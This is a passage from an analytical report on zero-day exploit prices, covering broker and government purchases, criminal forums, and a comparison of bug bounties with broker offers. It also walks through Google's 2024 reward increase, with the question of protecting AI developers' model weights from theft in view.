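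Zerodium advertised similar prices at the end of the same period, offering $80,000 for a Reader exploit with a sandbox escape and $50,000 for a Flash exploit without one. Advertised and paid prices did not differ much in 2015, at least for ordinary desktop software.

The evidence about US government purchases varies more in quality:

- Miller sold a Linux exploit to a US agency for $50,000 by 2007, according to the compilation, which cites his own account.
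- In 2012, Forbes reported that a broker called the Grugq had sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000. This was the top of the range that Forbes gave for iPhone exploits that year.
- In 2021, the Washington Post reported that the FBI had paid Azimuth Security $900,000 to get into the locked iPhone of one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Azimuth later became part of Trenchant.
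- The US intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 included $25.1 million for the National Security Agency (NSA) to buy software vulnerabilities covertly.

The NSA figure gives a rough idea of how many exploits a leading agency bought. In 2011 the US company Endgame was selling subscriptions to 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. The NSA's budget would have bought about 250 a year at that price, or four or five at Crowdfense's 2024 prices for iPhone exploits. The NSA also has its own researchers, so it bought only part of its supply.

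Some buyers pay for the result and leave the method to the contractor. Ellis cites a March 2025 US indictment of people linked to i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for China's security services. The indictment alleged that i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. The company might have used a zero-day, an n-day or a stolen password. Even $75,000 is less than Hacking Team paid for the Reader exploit.

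Brokers occasionally publish figures. Crowdfense announced that it had paid $4.5 million for four "top cyber capabilities" in two months, out of an initial budget of $10 million. The average of about $1.1 million is far more than Hacking Team paid for any exploit. Nobody outside Crowdfense has confirmed these payments, and brokers have a reason to publicise large payments because they want to attract sellers.

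| Purchase | Date | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero, eight components | 2022–2025 | Up to $4 million promised, $1.3 million paid | Court records and official statement |
| Operation Zero, highest single contract | 2023 | $2 million promised | Court records |
| Hacking Team, three Flash exploits, non-exclusive | 2013–2015 | $39,000–45,000 each | Leaked emails |
| Hacking Team, Reader exploit, exclusive | 2014–2015 | $80,500 | Leaked emails |
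| Hacking Team, Windows exploit, exclusive | 2014 | $95,000 | Leaked emails |
| NSA, all covert purchases | 2013 | $25.1 million a year | Leaked budget |
| FBI, access to one iPhone model | 2016 | $900,000 | Press |
| US contractor, iPhone exploit | 2012 | $250,000 | Press |
| US agency, Linux exploit | By 2007 | $50,000 | Seller's own account |
| Crowdfense, four capabilities | First program | $4.5 million in total | Broker's press release |
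| i-Soon's customers, one email account | Indictment in 2025 | $10,000–75,000 | Allegation in an indictment |

### Why sellers get less than the advertised price

Both Ellis and the compilation compare the $20 million that Operation Zero advertised with the average of about $162,000 that Williams received per component, which is a 124-fold difference. This comparison exaggerates the gap between advertised and actual prices, because the $20 million was for a complete chain against a phone, while Williams sold components, and because the $162,000 leaves out money that Operation Zero had promised but not yet paid. His largest contract was for a tenth of the advertised maximum, and it may have covered only part of a chain.

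Advertising a high price costs a broker almost nothing, because the broker pays only if somebody delivers an exploit that meets every condition. The announcement also attracts sellers with less valuable goods. Prosecutors said Williams chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rate on the open market. He made a $2 million sale to the broker two months after it announced its $20 million price.

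Sellers also bargain from a weak position. Miller explained that an exploit can lose nearly all its value overnight if the maker patches the flaw or another researcher publishes it, so a seller can't wait long for a better price. High-end sales in 2007 usually took one to two months and sometimes more than four. Sellers also risk giving the flaw away while describing it. Even if they reveal only the version in which a bug first appeared, the buyer can look up what changed in that version and may find the bug.

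According to the compilation, one agency offered Miller $80,000 for his exploit on condition that it worked on a particular version of Linux, and the two sides settled on $50,000 without the condition. Another agency had offered only $10,000.

Buyers also have reason to withhold some of the payment, since they can rarely prove that a seller has broken an exclusive deal. Paying in instalments gives the seller a reason to keep the exploit secret, but an early patch or an arrest can then reduce the total the seller receives. Hacking Team paid for two of the Flash exploits in three monthly instalments, with half or more up front.

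According to the compilation, brokers have historically paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximums. The documented sales are too few and too old to confirm this range. The Hacking Team examples compare the final price with the seller's opening price, not with an advertised maximum: $80,500 against $100,000, and $95,000 against $150,000.

The public record probably understates what the best exploits sell for. Most known deals became public because somebody leaked files or committed a crime, and buyers of the most valuable exploits are likely to be better at keeping secrets. Williams also had unusual reasons to accept a low price, because he was selling stolen goods to a single buyer. A company that can sell the same tool to several governments for years will value it far more highly. Williams told the FBI that just two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million, apparently meaning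 the revenue that Trenchant could lose. The court ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to repay, Zero Day reported.

### Criminal forums

Criminals also buy and sell exploits on forums, mostly for ordinary business software. The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied advertisements for zero-day exploits on these forums from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 32 percent of the offers targeted Microsoft products and 15 percent targeted WordPress, mainly its plugins. Linux and the network equipment maker Fortinet accounted for about 7 percent each. Some deals closed in under six hours, compared with the months Miller described.

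Of the offers, 34 percent were for exploits that run code remotely, and 27 percent were for exploits that gain higher privileges on a machine the attacker has already entered. Both kinds would be useful for stealing weights. Sellers said that 44 percent of the exploits worked on systems reachable from the internet, but BI.ZONE did not confirm that the exploits worked.

According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77 percent of the flaws that cybercriminals offered for sale never received a public description. Some of these were probably scams or never existed. The rest could be real flaws that criminals knew about and the makers did not.

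Forum prices overlap with the lower end of what brokers pay. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes an exploit for Joomla, a system for running websites, at $80,000. It also gives a range of $50,000 to $250,000 for Windows exploits on Russian-language forums in 2024. A criminal group in RAND's OC3 category, with a budget of up to $1 million, could afford several of these exploits for a single operation.

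### How states get exploits without buying them

A state with its own researchers would pay the broker's price only if it chose to buy an exploit. Developing one in house takes paid staff and time, which rarely appear in public budgets. The compilation reports no confirmed price for any exploit bought by Iran or North Korea. It cites an August 2024 attack in which North Korean hackers combined a zero-day in Chrome with another in Windows, and reports no record of a purchase. Secret purchases leave few traces, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that North Korea developed both exploits itself.

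China also learns of software flaws through the mandatory reporting that Nevo described. According to Ellis, the rules date from 2021, require reports within 48 hours and restrict what researchers may disclose abroad. A researcher in China who finds a flaw in a US company's software may therefore have to tell the Chinese state about it while the company is still working on a patch. The state pays nothing, and a larger bounty from the US company would not change the legal duty.

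China appears to use some of the software flaws it receives, judging by when it publishes them. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, runs one of the country's vulnerability databases. Ellis reports that this database publishes a flaw before its US equivalent 43 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of the time when Chinese hacking groups are exploiting the flaw. Someone also changed the publication dates of 267 entries afterward. The simplest explanation is that the ministry delays publishing a flaw while its hackers are using it, although the figures alone cannot prove this.

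States can also get exploits cheaply through contests. In 2018, Beijing stopped Chinese researchers from competing in Pwn2Own, an international hacking contest, and they began competing at home in the Tianfu Cup. That year a researcher won $200,000 there for an exploit chain that took over an iPhone through its browser, and Chinese authorities later used the chain against Uyghurs, according to MIT Technology Review reporting cited in the compilation. Zerodium's top price for an iPhone exploit at the time was $1.5 million.

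### What one more operation costs

RAND's warning about exploit prices follows from states' ability to attack new targets with resources they already have. An intelligence agency that decides to steal an AI developer's weights already employs exploit developers, runs servers to hide its traffic and holds a stock of working exploits, all of which it would pay for anyway. Attacking one more company adds only the cost of staffing the operation and doing some work to adapt the tools to the target, plus the risk of losing an exploit if somebody notices.

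Suppose a state spends D to buy or develop an exploit and M to maintain it over its life, and uses it in n operations that each cost c to run. The average cost of an operation is (D + M) / n + c. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more operation, is c + p × V, where p is the chance that this operation exposes the exploit and V is the value to the state of the exploit's remaining uses. The marginal cost does not include D, the original price.

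In a hypothetical example, if a state spends $7 million to buy and maintain an exploit chain and uses it 70 times, the chain adds $100,000 to the average cost of each operation. If the chain's remaining uses are worth $3.5 million and each operation has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the expected cost of one more use is $70,000, or 1 percent of what the state spent on the chain, plus running costs.

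Spyware companies also spread the cost of an exploit across many targets, so their prices follow a similar pattern. The compilation reproduces a leaked 2016 price list for Pegasus, the phone spyware sold by the Israeli company NSO Group. A government paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 per phone. Another 100 phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. In the same month that the New York Times reported these prices, Zerodium raised its offer for a single iPhone exploit to $1.5 million. At the lower rate, a customer could add a target for about half a percent of the price of one exploit. NSO presumably spent even less on each extra target, because its fees had to cover its costs and leave a profit.

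An attack can cost less than the highest broker prices suggest. RAND gives an OC4 operation a budget of up to $10 million. Crowdfense's 2024 maximum prices for one iPhone exploit and one Chrome exploit would use all of it, leaving nothing to pay 100 people for a year. Yet RAND's experts thought that an OC4 operation would very probably succeed in using a zero-day against an average technology company. Attackers can reuse exploits, and exploits for servers and business software are much cheaper, which helps explain the experts' view.

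Marginal cost is not always low. Some states have no stock of exploits and buy them for each target, so they pay most of the price each time. An AI developer may also run software that no other organisation uses. An exploit for that software has only one possible target, so its full cost falls on one operation, or a few against the same developer.

The risk of exposure can matter more than either. Ellis calls a detected exploit "worse than worthless", because it can reveal who was behind the attack and help defenders recognise the attacker's other tools. A state may therefore save its best exploits for targets that justify the risk, which could well include a frontier model's weights. If AI tools shorten the time before somebody else finds and patches a flaw, V falls and the state has less reason to save the exploit. A developer that detects intrusions well raises p, which makes attacking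 it more expensive even if broker prices stay the same.

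## How large is the gap for comparable bugs?

For comparable bugs, the broker Crowdfense mostly advertises two to seven times the matching bounty or contest prize. A seller has to do more work to earn the broker's price and may never receive all of it, so a bounty worth a tenth of that price can be about as attractive. No broker publishes a price for flaws in an AI developer's own service, so the gap for those can't be measured this way.

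### Matched prices

The broker prices below come from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which compiled several buyers' public price lists in early 2026. TrendAI is the part of Trend Micro that runs the Zero Day Initiative and the Pwn2Own hacking contest. For Microsoft and VMware products, the table uses Pwn2Own prizes, including those in the Zero Day Initiative's 2026 rules for attacks on hypervisors. Microsoft's own Hyper-V bounty has the same $250,000 maximum.

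| Target | Bounty or prize | Crowdfense list price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $2 million (Apple) | $5–7 million | 2.5–3.5 |
| iPhone, one-click chain through Safari | $1 million (Apple) | $2.5–3.5 million | 2.5–3.5 |
| Android, zero-click chain | $750,000, or $1.5 million if it survives a restart (Google) | $5 million | 3.3–6.7 |
| Chrome on a desktop, full chain | $250,000 (Google) | $1.5 million | 6 |
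| Hyper-V, escape from a virtual machine | $250,000 (Pwn2Own) | $500,000 | 2 |
| ESXi, escape from a virtual machine | $150,000 (Pwn2Own) | $500,000 | 3.3 |
| KVM, escape from a virtual machine | $250,000 (Google) | Not listed | No match |
| Windows, privilege escalation | $30,000–90,000 (Pwn2Own, 2024) | $100,000 | 1.1–3.3 |
| Linux, privilege escalation | No maker's bounty | $100,000 | No match |
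| Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix device, remote takeover | Outside Pwn2Own's scope | $100,000 | No match |
| Ivanti or F5 device, remote takeover | No matching prize | Listed without a price | No match |
| AI developer's own service | $100,000 before bonuses (OpenAI) | Not listed | No match |

The iPhone rows are the closest matches, since Apple and Crowdfense both want an attack that takes over the whole phone. This gap used to be much wider. Forbes journalist Greenberg (2012) wrote that a researcher could report an iPhone flaw to Apple for fame and consulting work, or to the Zero Day Initiative for up to $10,000. The $250,000 sale that a broker arranged at about that time was 25 times that maximum. Operation Zero's advertised $20 million would be ten times Apple's current maximum, but there is no record of anyone receiving it.

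The ratios in the other rows are less certain. Google's Android reward is for an attack on the security chip in its own Pixel phones, while Crowdfense's price covers Android phones in general. Counting Google's extra reward for defeating MiraclePtr would halve the Chrome ratio to three. Crowdfense pays $2–3 million for a Chrome chain on a phone, or 8 to 12 times Google's reward, but that chain must also take control of the phone's operating system.

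Bounties for the same result can differ as much as bounties and broker prices do. Google offered $250,000 for an escape from KVM, while Pwn2Own pays $50,000. Linux has no single maker to set a reward for privilege escalation, which turns limited access to a machine into full control. But Google has at times offered more than $100,000 for Linux kernel exploits through its own contest, so there may be no gap between bounties and broker prices for Linux.

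TrendAI reports that brokers pay 20 to 40 times as much as Pwn2Own for phone attacks but only 2 to 5 times as much for attacks on home and small-office devices. It concludes that flaws in edge devices, such as VPN gateways and firewalls, are cheap for the access they provide. The phone ratio is high because TrendAI used Pwn2Own prizes of $150,000 to $250,000 instead of Apple's bounty. For home routers, its figures of $3,000–25,000 for bounties and $50,000 for brokers give ratios of 2 to 17. The ratios are poor evidence for TrendAI's conclusion because they depend so much on the choice of bounty. The conclusion is still plausible, since $100,000 is a low price for a way into a company's network.

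The gap may be smaller when comparing what buyers actually paid. *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that Google paid that sum for a single flaw that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox. Operation Zero promised Williams an average of twice as much per component but paid him an average of only about $162,000, though his components may have targeted very different products. But the security company Calif received only $117,000 for a chain of five Chrome vulnerabilities that took three months of part-time work, according to its *Journey to Root, Episode I*.

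### What a seller does for the higher price

A broker's customer and a company running a bug bounty are buying different things. Pesoli and colleagues model the price of any security finding as a function of its usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity and operational limits, legal and disclosure risk, and available substitutes. A company that wants to fix a flaw has no reason to pay for exclusivity.

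A researcher who sells an exploit exclusively can't present it at a conference, take public credit for it or sell it again. Maintenance can also be expensive. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that costs $200,000 a month to maintain. A seller who bore that cost for 18 months would spend $3.6 million, more than half the price.

Brokers also take longer to pay. The instalments on larger deals at Shwartz's brokerage ran for three to six months, according to Ellis, whereas Apple now processes some rewards as soon as it has verified the attack, even before it has a fix. A patch can end a broker's instalments early, and patches may come sooner now that AI tools find so many flaws. Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities doubled in 2026. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) proposes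 the name "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that buyers must assume the zero-day will not last.

Former brokers report commissions of about 15 to 17 percent, either taken from the seller's proceeds or added to the buyer's price. The Grugq, who brokered the 2012 iPhone sale, took 15 percent of the $250,000, which left the developer $212,500. Shwartz's clients paid his fee on top of the price. A buyer with a fixed budget would presumably offer less to cover the fee, so the seller probably bears some of it either way. Crowdfense buys exploits itself, and a researcher who deals with it directly may pay no commission.

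Export rules and sanctions add a legal risk that depends on the buyer and the seller's country. Some people also refuse to sell for moral reasons. Adriel Desautels of the broker Netragard learned from the 2015 Hacking Team leak that his client had supplied oppressive governments. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs* reports that he left the trade because he couldn't tell who he was really selling to. Katie Moussouris, who persuaded Microsoft to start a bounty program, told the student news service Medill on the Hill that researchers had already been reporting flaws to Microsoft for free when they could have sold them.

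### The seller's expected return

A simple formula puts these costs together. For a sale to a broker, the expected net return is

L × a × s × (1 − c) − E − H

where L is the price the buyer agrees to pay if it accepts the exploit, a is the chance that it accepts, s is the share of the instalments the seller can expect to receive, and c is the commission. E is the cost of the extra engineering that a broker requires and a bounty program does not. H is the sum that would just compensate the seller for the legal risk and any moral discomfort. For a bounty, the expected return is

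B × q + r

where B is the reward, q is the chance that the program pays it, and r is the value of public credit to the researcher.

Suppose a broker lists an exploit at $1 million. The seller has a 40% chance of acceptance, expects to receive 70% of the instalments and keeps 85% after commission. This example leaves out H and r for now. The expected payment is $1 million × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.85, or $238,000. The extra engineering costs $150,000, which the seller has to spend before knowing whether the buyer will accept, so $88,000 remains. A $100,000 bounty with a 90% chance of being paid is worth $90,000. The two options are almost equal even though the list price is ten times the bounty.

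These inputs are illustrative, apart from the commission, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Change to the example | Broker | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| None | $88,000 | $90,000 |
| The broker charges no commission | $130,000 | $90,000 |
| Chance of acceptance is 0.8 | $326,000 | $90,000 |
| Extra engineering costs $30,000 | $208,000 | $90,000 |
| Buyer agrees to only half the list price | −$31,000 | $90,000 |
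| Bounty is $250,000 | $88,000 | $225,000 |
| Bounty program pays with probability 0.3 | $88,000 | $30,000 |
| Established seller: 0.8 chance of acceptance, 0.8 of instalments, no commission, $50,000 of engineering | $590,000 | $90,000 |

Selling to a broker is clearly better when the seller already has a reliable exploit and a buyer who trusts them, or when the bounty program is unlikely to pay. With the example's original probabilities, the broker's price has to exceed 3.8 times the bounty plus 4.2 times the cost of the extra engineering for the broker to be the better choice. The iPhone ratios in the table of matched prices are all below 3.8, so a seller with those odds would do better with Apple even if the extra engineering cost nothing. If the chance of acceptance were 0.8, a $6 million broker price would be better than Apple's $2 million bounty if the extra engineering cost less than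 about $1.05 million.

The formula leaves out the chance that a seller who tries a broker first can still report the flaw if the buyer declines. In the original example, with a 60% chance of rejection and a 50% chance that the bounty program would still pay, this raises the expected payoff of trying the broker first by $30,000, to $118,000, and makes it the better first choice. The advantage shrinks if other people are likely to find the flaw while the seller negotiates. It also matters less to a researcher who would rather not sell to a broker.

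Bounty payments are uncertain too. One version of the Chrome chain that earned XBOW $250,000 nearly failed because it relied on a bug that Google already knew about, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). XBOW had prepared replacements for each part and swapped in another bug, which a researcher with only one bug could not have done. A program can also close, and q is zero while it is closed. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software after a surge of automated and often invalid submissions.

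AI also lowers the cost of engineering, which makes selling to the broker more attractive. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt estimated that a Chrome chain used to take a team of four about six to nine months. XBOW's first chain took two months. The chain that won the reward took six days and cost about $40,000 in AI charges, though it built on months of earlier work. If the extra engineering in the original example cost $40,000 instead of $150,000, the seller's return from the broker would rise by $110,000. That gain would be cancelled if the share of instalments the seller expects to receive fell from 70 percent to about 38 percent. AI tools that find and expose flaws faster could reduce the share that much, but there is no public data on how often sellers lose instalments.

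### Flaws in one developer's own service

An AI developer might write its own service for sending model files to its servers, and a bug in that service could let an outsider request a file without permission. The bug could be worth more to someone stealing weights than any exploit in the table, but no broker lists a price for it.

Brokers advertise prices for products that many of their customers' targets use. A flaw in one company's service has only a few possible buyers. The company can also fix its own servers at once, while an iPhone flaw still works against people who haven't installed the update. Police and intelligence agencies that want to read someone's messages for months would pay much less for access that could end any day.

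A thief who wants model weights may need access only once. To that thief, a flaw is worth up to the value of the weights multiplied by how much the flaw raises the chance of stealing them. Suppose a state values the weights at $200 million, roughly what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. If the flaw raises its chance of success by ten percentage points, the flaw is worth up to $20 million to that state. But if a $2 million bribe would raise its chances by as much and carry no more risk, the state has no reason to pay much more than $2 million for the flaw. Because the price depends on the buyer and its alternatives, the lack of a list price doesn't show that demand is low.

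The closest public prices are for access to particular organisations. According to Ellis, leaked files show that the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged roughly $55,000 to compromise Vietnam's economy ministry. In a shorter edition of the same work, Ellis puts the price of taking over a cloud account at $5,000. These prices are low because weakly defended targets cost little to break into. An AI developer that protected its weights well would cost more to attack, and the weights might be worth far more than a ministry's email.

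A researcher who found such a flaw would struggle to sell it. They would not know what it was worth to the final buyer, and with so few buyers, they could not rely on competition to raise the price. A sale is still possible without a list price, since Crowdfense invites offers of "exclusive capabilities" at $10,000 to $9 million, according to Security Affairs.

The researcher would also take a greater legal risk than someone selling a phone exploit. A researcher can test a phone exploit on their own phone, but has to test a flaw in an online service on the company's servers. The bounty program permits this only for researchers who follow its rules, and selling the flaw would break them. In the formula, H is large for anyone the developer's government could prosecute. This probably makes the developer's bounty the better choice for most independent researchers, even at $100,000. The legal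 risk does little to deter someone who works for a foreign intelligence agency or lives under its protection.

### Should bounties match broker prices?

Developers have a good argument for paying less than brokers. The blog post *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* points out that a developer can use a vulnerability as soon as it learns of it, while an attacker first has to turn it into a reliable exploit. Writing the exploit takes time that a good bug hunter could spend finding more bugs. A hunter who earns $300,000 a year from bounties gives up $50,000 by spending two months on an exploit. The post therefore recommends that developers reward any vulnerability on the critical path of an exploit, without paying less when protections make it harder to use, and put their effort into making exploits expensive to write.

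This argument is strongest for memory errors in browsers and phones. According to the post, some design and logic flaws are trivial to exploit, and a missing permission check in an AI developer's service could be one of them. Selling such a flaw takes almost no extra engineering, so the finder has less reason to prefer the bounty, and the developer has to rely on legal risk, conscience and the difficulty of finding a buyer to deter a sale.

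There is also a formal case for paying less. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a race between n expert bounty hunters and m criminal hackers to find a severe flaw first. The bounty that maximises the company's profit is

B* = ½ [T + (k₁ / k₂) W − r] − ½ k₁ (m + n)(m + n − 1) / (m K)

where T is the company's loss if a criminal finds the flaw first, W is the criminal's expected gain, and r is again the value of public credit to a hunter. The search costs of hunters and criminals are k₁ and k₂, and K is the probability that a severe flaw remains when the company releases the software. The last term lowers the bounty when many hunters are already searching or when a severe flaw is unlikely to remain, because a higher reward then achieves less.

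In the model, if hunters and criminals have the same search costs, each extra dollar of criminal gain raises the best bounty by only 50 cents, and each dollar's worth of public credit lowers it by 50 cents. If AI lowers criminals' search costs more than hunters', the best bounty rises. But once the criminals' advantage is large enough, hunters have no chance of finding the flaw first at the profit-maximising bounty, and a higher bounty would cost the company more than it saved.

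But the model can't be used to determine whether low bounties drive researchers to brokers, because everyone in it is permanently either a hunter or a criminal. Gal-Or and colleagues leave the study of people who might switch sides to future work. The model also includes only the company's own losses. If somebody used stolen weights to attack a third party, T would exclude much of the harm, and the bounty that was best for the company would be too low for everyone else.

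Researchers who could switch between reporting bugs and selling them are the main reason to worry about the gap. An unknown researcher may have a poor chance of completing a sale, because the top of the market depends on trust. The exploit developer Mark Dowd, whose interview Ellis paraphrases, recalled that for most of its independent existence his company accepted new customers only through introductions from existing ones. A researcher who already has such contacts, and the tools to make exploits reliable, is like the established seller in the table of variations. To match that seller's $590,000, a bounty that paid with probability 0.9 would have to be about $656,000. That is more than six times OpenAI's base maximum and close to four times its maximum with bonuses.

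A bounty therefore doesn't have to match broker prices to win reports from most hunters, who lack buyers, dislike the trade or would have to do a lot of extra work to sell. The gap probably diverts some of the best finds from bounty programs, because the researchers who would gain most from selling are also among the most likely to find the bugs a well-funded attacker would use. The number of such researchers is unknown, and some of them work full-time for governments or exploit companies and may not be free to report a flaw at any price.

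## Do higher rewards bring in more serious bugs?

Higher rewards seem to bring in more serious bugs. After Google roughly tripled its top reward in July 2024, bug hunters reported about three bugs a month in its most sensitive systems, compared with one every three months before. But that result is based on only about 26 bugs, and there is no evidence that anyone would have sold or used them if Google had paid less. Large numbers of AI-written reports have since led several organisations to cut, split or suspend their bounty programs.

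### Google's 2024 reward increase

Google had hardly changed the rewards in its main bounty program since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important products stayed about the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal records to study what happened next.

Their data cover 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, excluding duplicates and bugs from grants or special events. For comparison, they used 367 bugs that 199 researchers reported to two Google programs whose published rewards did not change, one for abuse of Google's services and one for its open-source software. The main analysis stops at the end of 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and many bug hunters began using AI tools, which makes later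 changes hard to attribute to Google's increase.

The simplest test compares the average number of bugs reported per month before and after the reward increase. Google's program went from 35.4 bugs a month to 48.3, a rise of 37 percent, while reports to the comparison programs rose by 11 percent. This test can mislead if reports were already increasing, since the later average would then be higher even without the larger rewards.

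A regression discontinuity deals with that problem by fitting one straight line to the months before the increase and another to the months after it. The equation is

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT

where Y is the number of bugs in a month, T is the number of months since July 2024 (negative for earlier months), and D is 0 before the increase and 1 from July onwards. The jump between the two lines in July is β₁. If nothing else changed that month, the jump is the immediate effect of the higher rewards. The change in slope is β₂, which matters because a serious bug can take months to find. A hunter who started looking in July might not report anything until October.

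The estimated jump for all bugs was 13 a month, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, so the higher rewards may have had no effect on the total. The evidence is better for bugs in the most sensitive tier, which covers Google's most important sites and flaws with global impact. These jumped by about two a month, and chance alone would produce a jump that large only about one time in 200. The number of reports that Google's reviewers marked "high merit", meaning exceptionally good, did not clearly jump in July but grew faster afterwards, as one would expect if good work takes time. For bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, neither the jump nor the change in trend was statistically clear.

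Wang and colleagues also estimated the elasticity, which is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google paid. An elasticity of 1 means bugs rise in proportion to rewards. In the most sensitive tier, bugs rose by 900 percent while the average reward rose by 124 percent, from about $7,400 to $16,600, which gives an elasticity of 7.24.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95 percent interval) |
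|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Most sensitive tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 (5.66 in an earlier version of the study) | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) in the earlier version |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.24 (0.26 in the earlier version) |

The tier describes how important the target is, while severity describes how much harm the attack can do. Hunters responded strongly to higher rewards for important targets, but the elasticity for high-severity bugs was 0.24, which implies that doubling the average reward would bring in only about a quarter more of them. A company can probably get people to look at a particular system by paying more, but getting them to find more damaging attacks looks much harder.

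### How much the Google result can bear

The large elasticity comes from very small counts. Hunters reported six bugs in the first 18 months (0.33 a month) and 20 in the next six (3.33 a month). If they had reported nine in the earlier period instead of six, the rise would have been 567 percent and the elasticity about 4.6. The interval of 2.20 to 32.44 reflects this uncertainty. Even its lower end means that the percentage rise in bugs was more than twice the percentage rise in rewards, but 7.24 is too uncertain to predict what another company would gain by raising its rewards. The high-merit result is fragile in the same way, since the two versions of the study differ by only six bugs.

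Google also redrew its categories when it raised the rewards. The old reward table had no column for what is now the most sensitive tier. The middle tier's share of bugs fell by about 15 percentage points, while the two most sensitive tiers gained about 11. Wang and colleagues interpret this as hunters moving to better-paid targets. If reviewers also began to classify similar bugs differently, some of the shift came from reclassification rather than from hunters changing targets.

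The average reward is an imperfect measure of price as well. In the comparison programs, it rose by 76 percent although the published rewards stayed the same, presumably because the mix of bugs changed. A shift towards higher-paying targets also raised the average in the main program, so the elasticity of 0.21 for all bugs may understate how strongly hunters respond to a higher published reward.

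The extra bugs were fairly cheap. Multiplying the number of bugs by the average reward suggests that Google's monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. The additional $148,000 bought about 13 more bugs a month, or roughly $11,500 each. The cost per extra bug was that high partly because Google also paid more for bugs that hunters would have reported anyway. Even counting only the three extra bugs in the most sensitive tier, Google paid about $50,000 for each, half of what Crowdfense pays for remote control of a single type of VPN device.

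One robustness check weakens the result for total bugs but not for serious ones. In October 2024 Google split off a separate bounty program for its cloud products, and the publicity may have attracted reports. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, which left 500, the monthly total no longer rose, but the numbers of bugs in the most sensitive tier and of high-merit reports still rose. A large grant in December 2024 drew some of the best researchers away from the main program, so this check may understate the effect of higher rewards on the total.

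The effect may also fade. High-merit reports and bugs in the most sensitive tier both tapered off later in 2025, although total reports kept growing. Perhaps hunters had already found the easier of these bugs.

### Who found the extra bugs

After Google raised its rewards, researchers who had already taken part in the program found fewer bugs in total, because some people always drop out, but they found more bugs in the most sensitive tier and more of high merit. Newcomers accounted for the rise in the total. Google did not attract more newcomers than before, but it attracted a few who were unusually productive. Most newcomers, as before, never found a valid bug.

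Wang and colleagues suggest that these productive newcomers may be professionals who had been working on other companies' programs. Very few came from Google's own comparison programs. If they did come from other companies, part of Google's gain was a loss for those companies, and a general rise in bounties would help each company less than Google's rise helped Google. An AI developer could also lose some of its best hunters if other companies raised their rewards and it did not.

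The study can't show that any of these bugs would otherwise have reached an attacker, because it counts only what people reported to Google. A hunter who reported a bug for $50,000 might have reported the same bug for $13,000, or Google's own engineers might have found it a month later. Wang and colleagues name the role of exploit brokers and the overlap with internal testing as open questions, and they could not check whether brokers changed their offers during the period. The study is good evidence that capable people look harder when a company pays more, but almost no evidence that higher rewards persuade people to report bugs they would have sold.

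### Why a higher bounty attracts effort

Gal-Or and colleagues' model of the race between hunters and criminals gives one account of how money turns into bugs. In the model, the effort that each expert hunter puts into finding severe flaws is

K(B + r) / (k₁(n + m))

where B is the bounty, r is the value of public credit, K is the probability that a severe flaw remains, k₁ is the hunter's search cost, and n and m are the numbers of hunters and criminals. Each hunter works harder for a larger reward but works less when more people are searching, because the program pays only the first to report.

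In this model, doubling the bounty can at most double each hunter's effort, and it raises effort by only half if the hunter values credit as much as the original bounty. The response in Google's most sensitive tier was much larger, which is easier to explain if hunters switched from other targets than if the same hunters worked harder. An extension of the model allows for this by letting higher bounties attract more skilled people.

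The model also favours small private programs. The number of experts that maximises the company's profit is

n* = ¼ [√(9m² − 10m + 1) − (m − 1)]

which is close to half the number of criminals when m is large. Against ten criminals a company should invite about five experts, and against 100 it should invite about 50. Inviting more would reduce each one's chance of winning, and so the effort each one makes. No company knows how many criminals are searching its software, so the formula is more useful as an argument for restraint than as a way to choose a number.

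However, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found that the number of bugs found across 35 public HackerOne programs rose proportionally faster than the number of hunters taking part. Programs with more bugs may attract more hunters, so this doesn't prove that inviting more people works. But Maillart and colleagues suggest that it might, because people have different skills and habits, and a new hunter can find bugs that all the others missed. Gal-Or and colleagues' baseline model treats all experts as alike, so an additional expert adds much less. For unusual and difficult flaws, the assumption that people differ seems more realistic.

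### What hunters want

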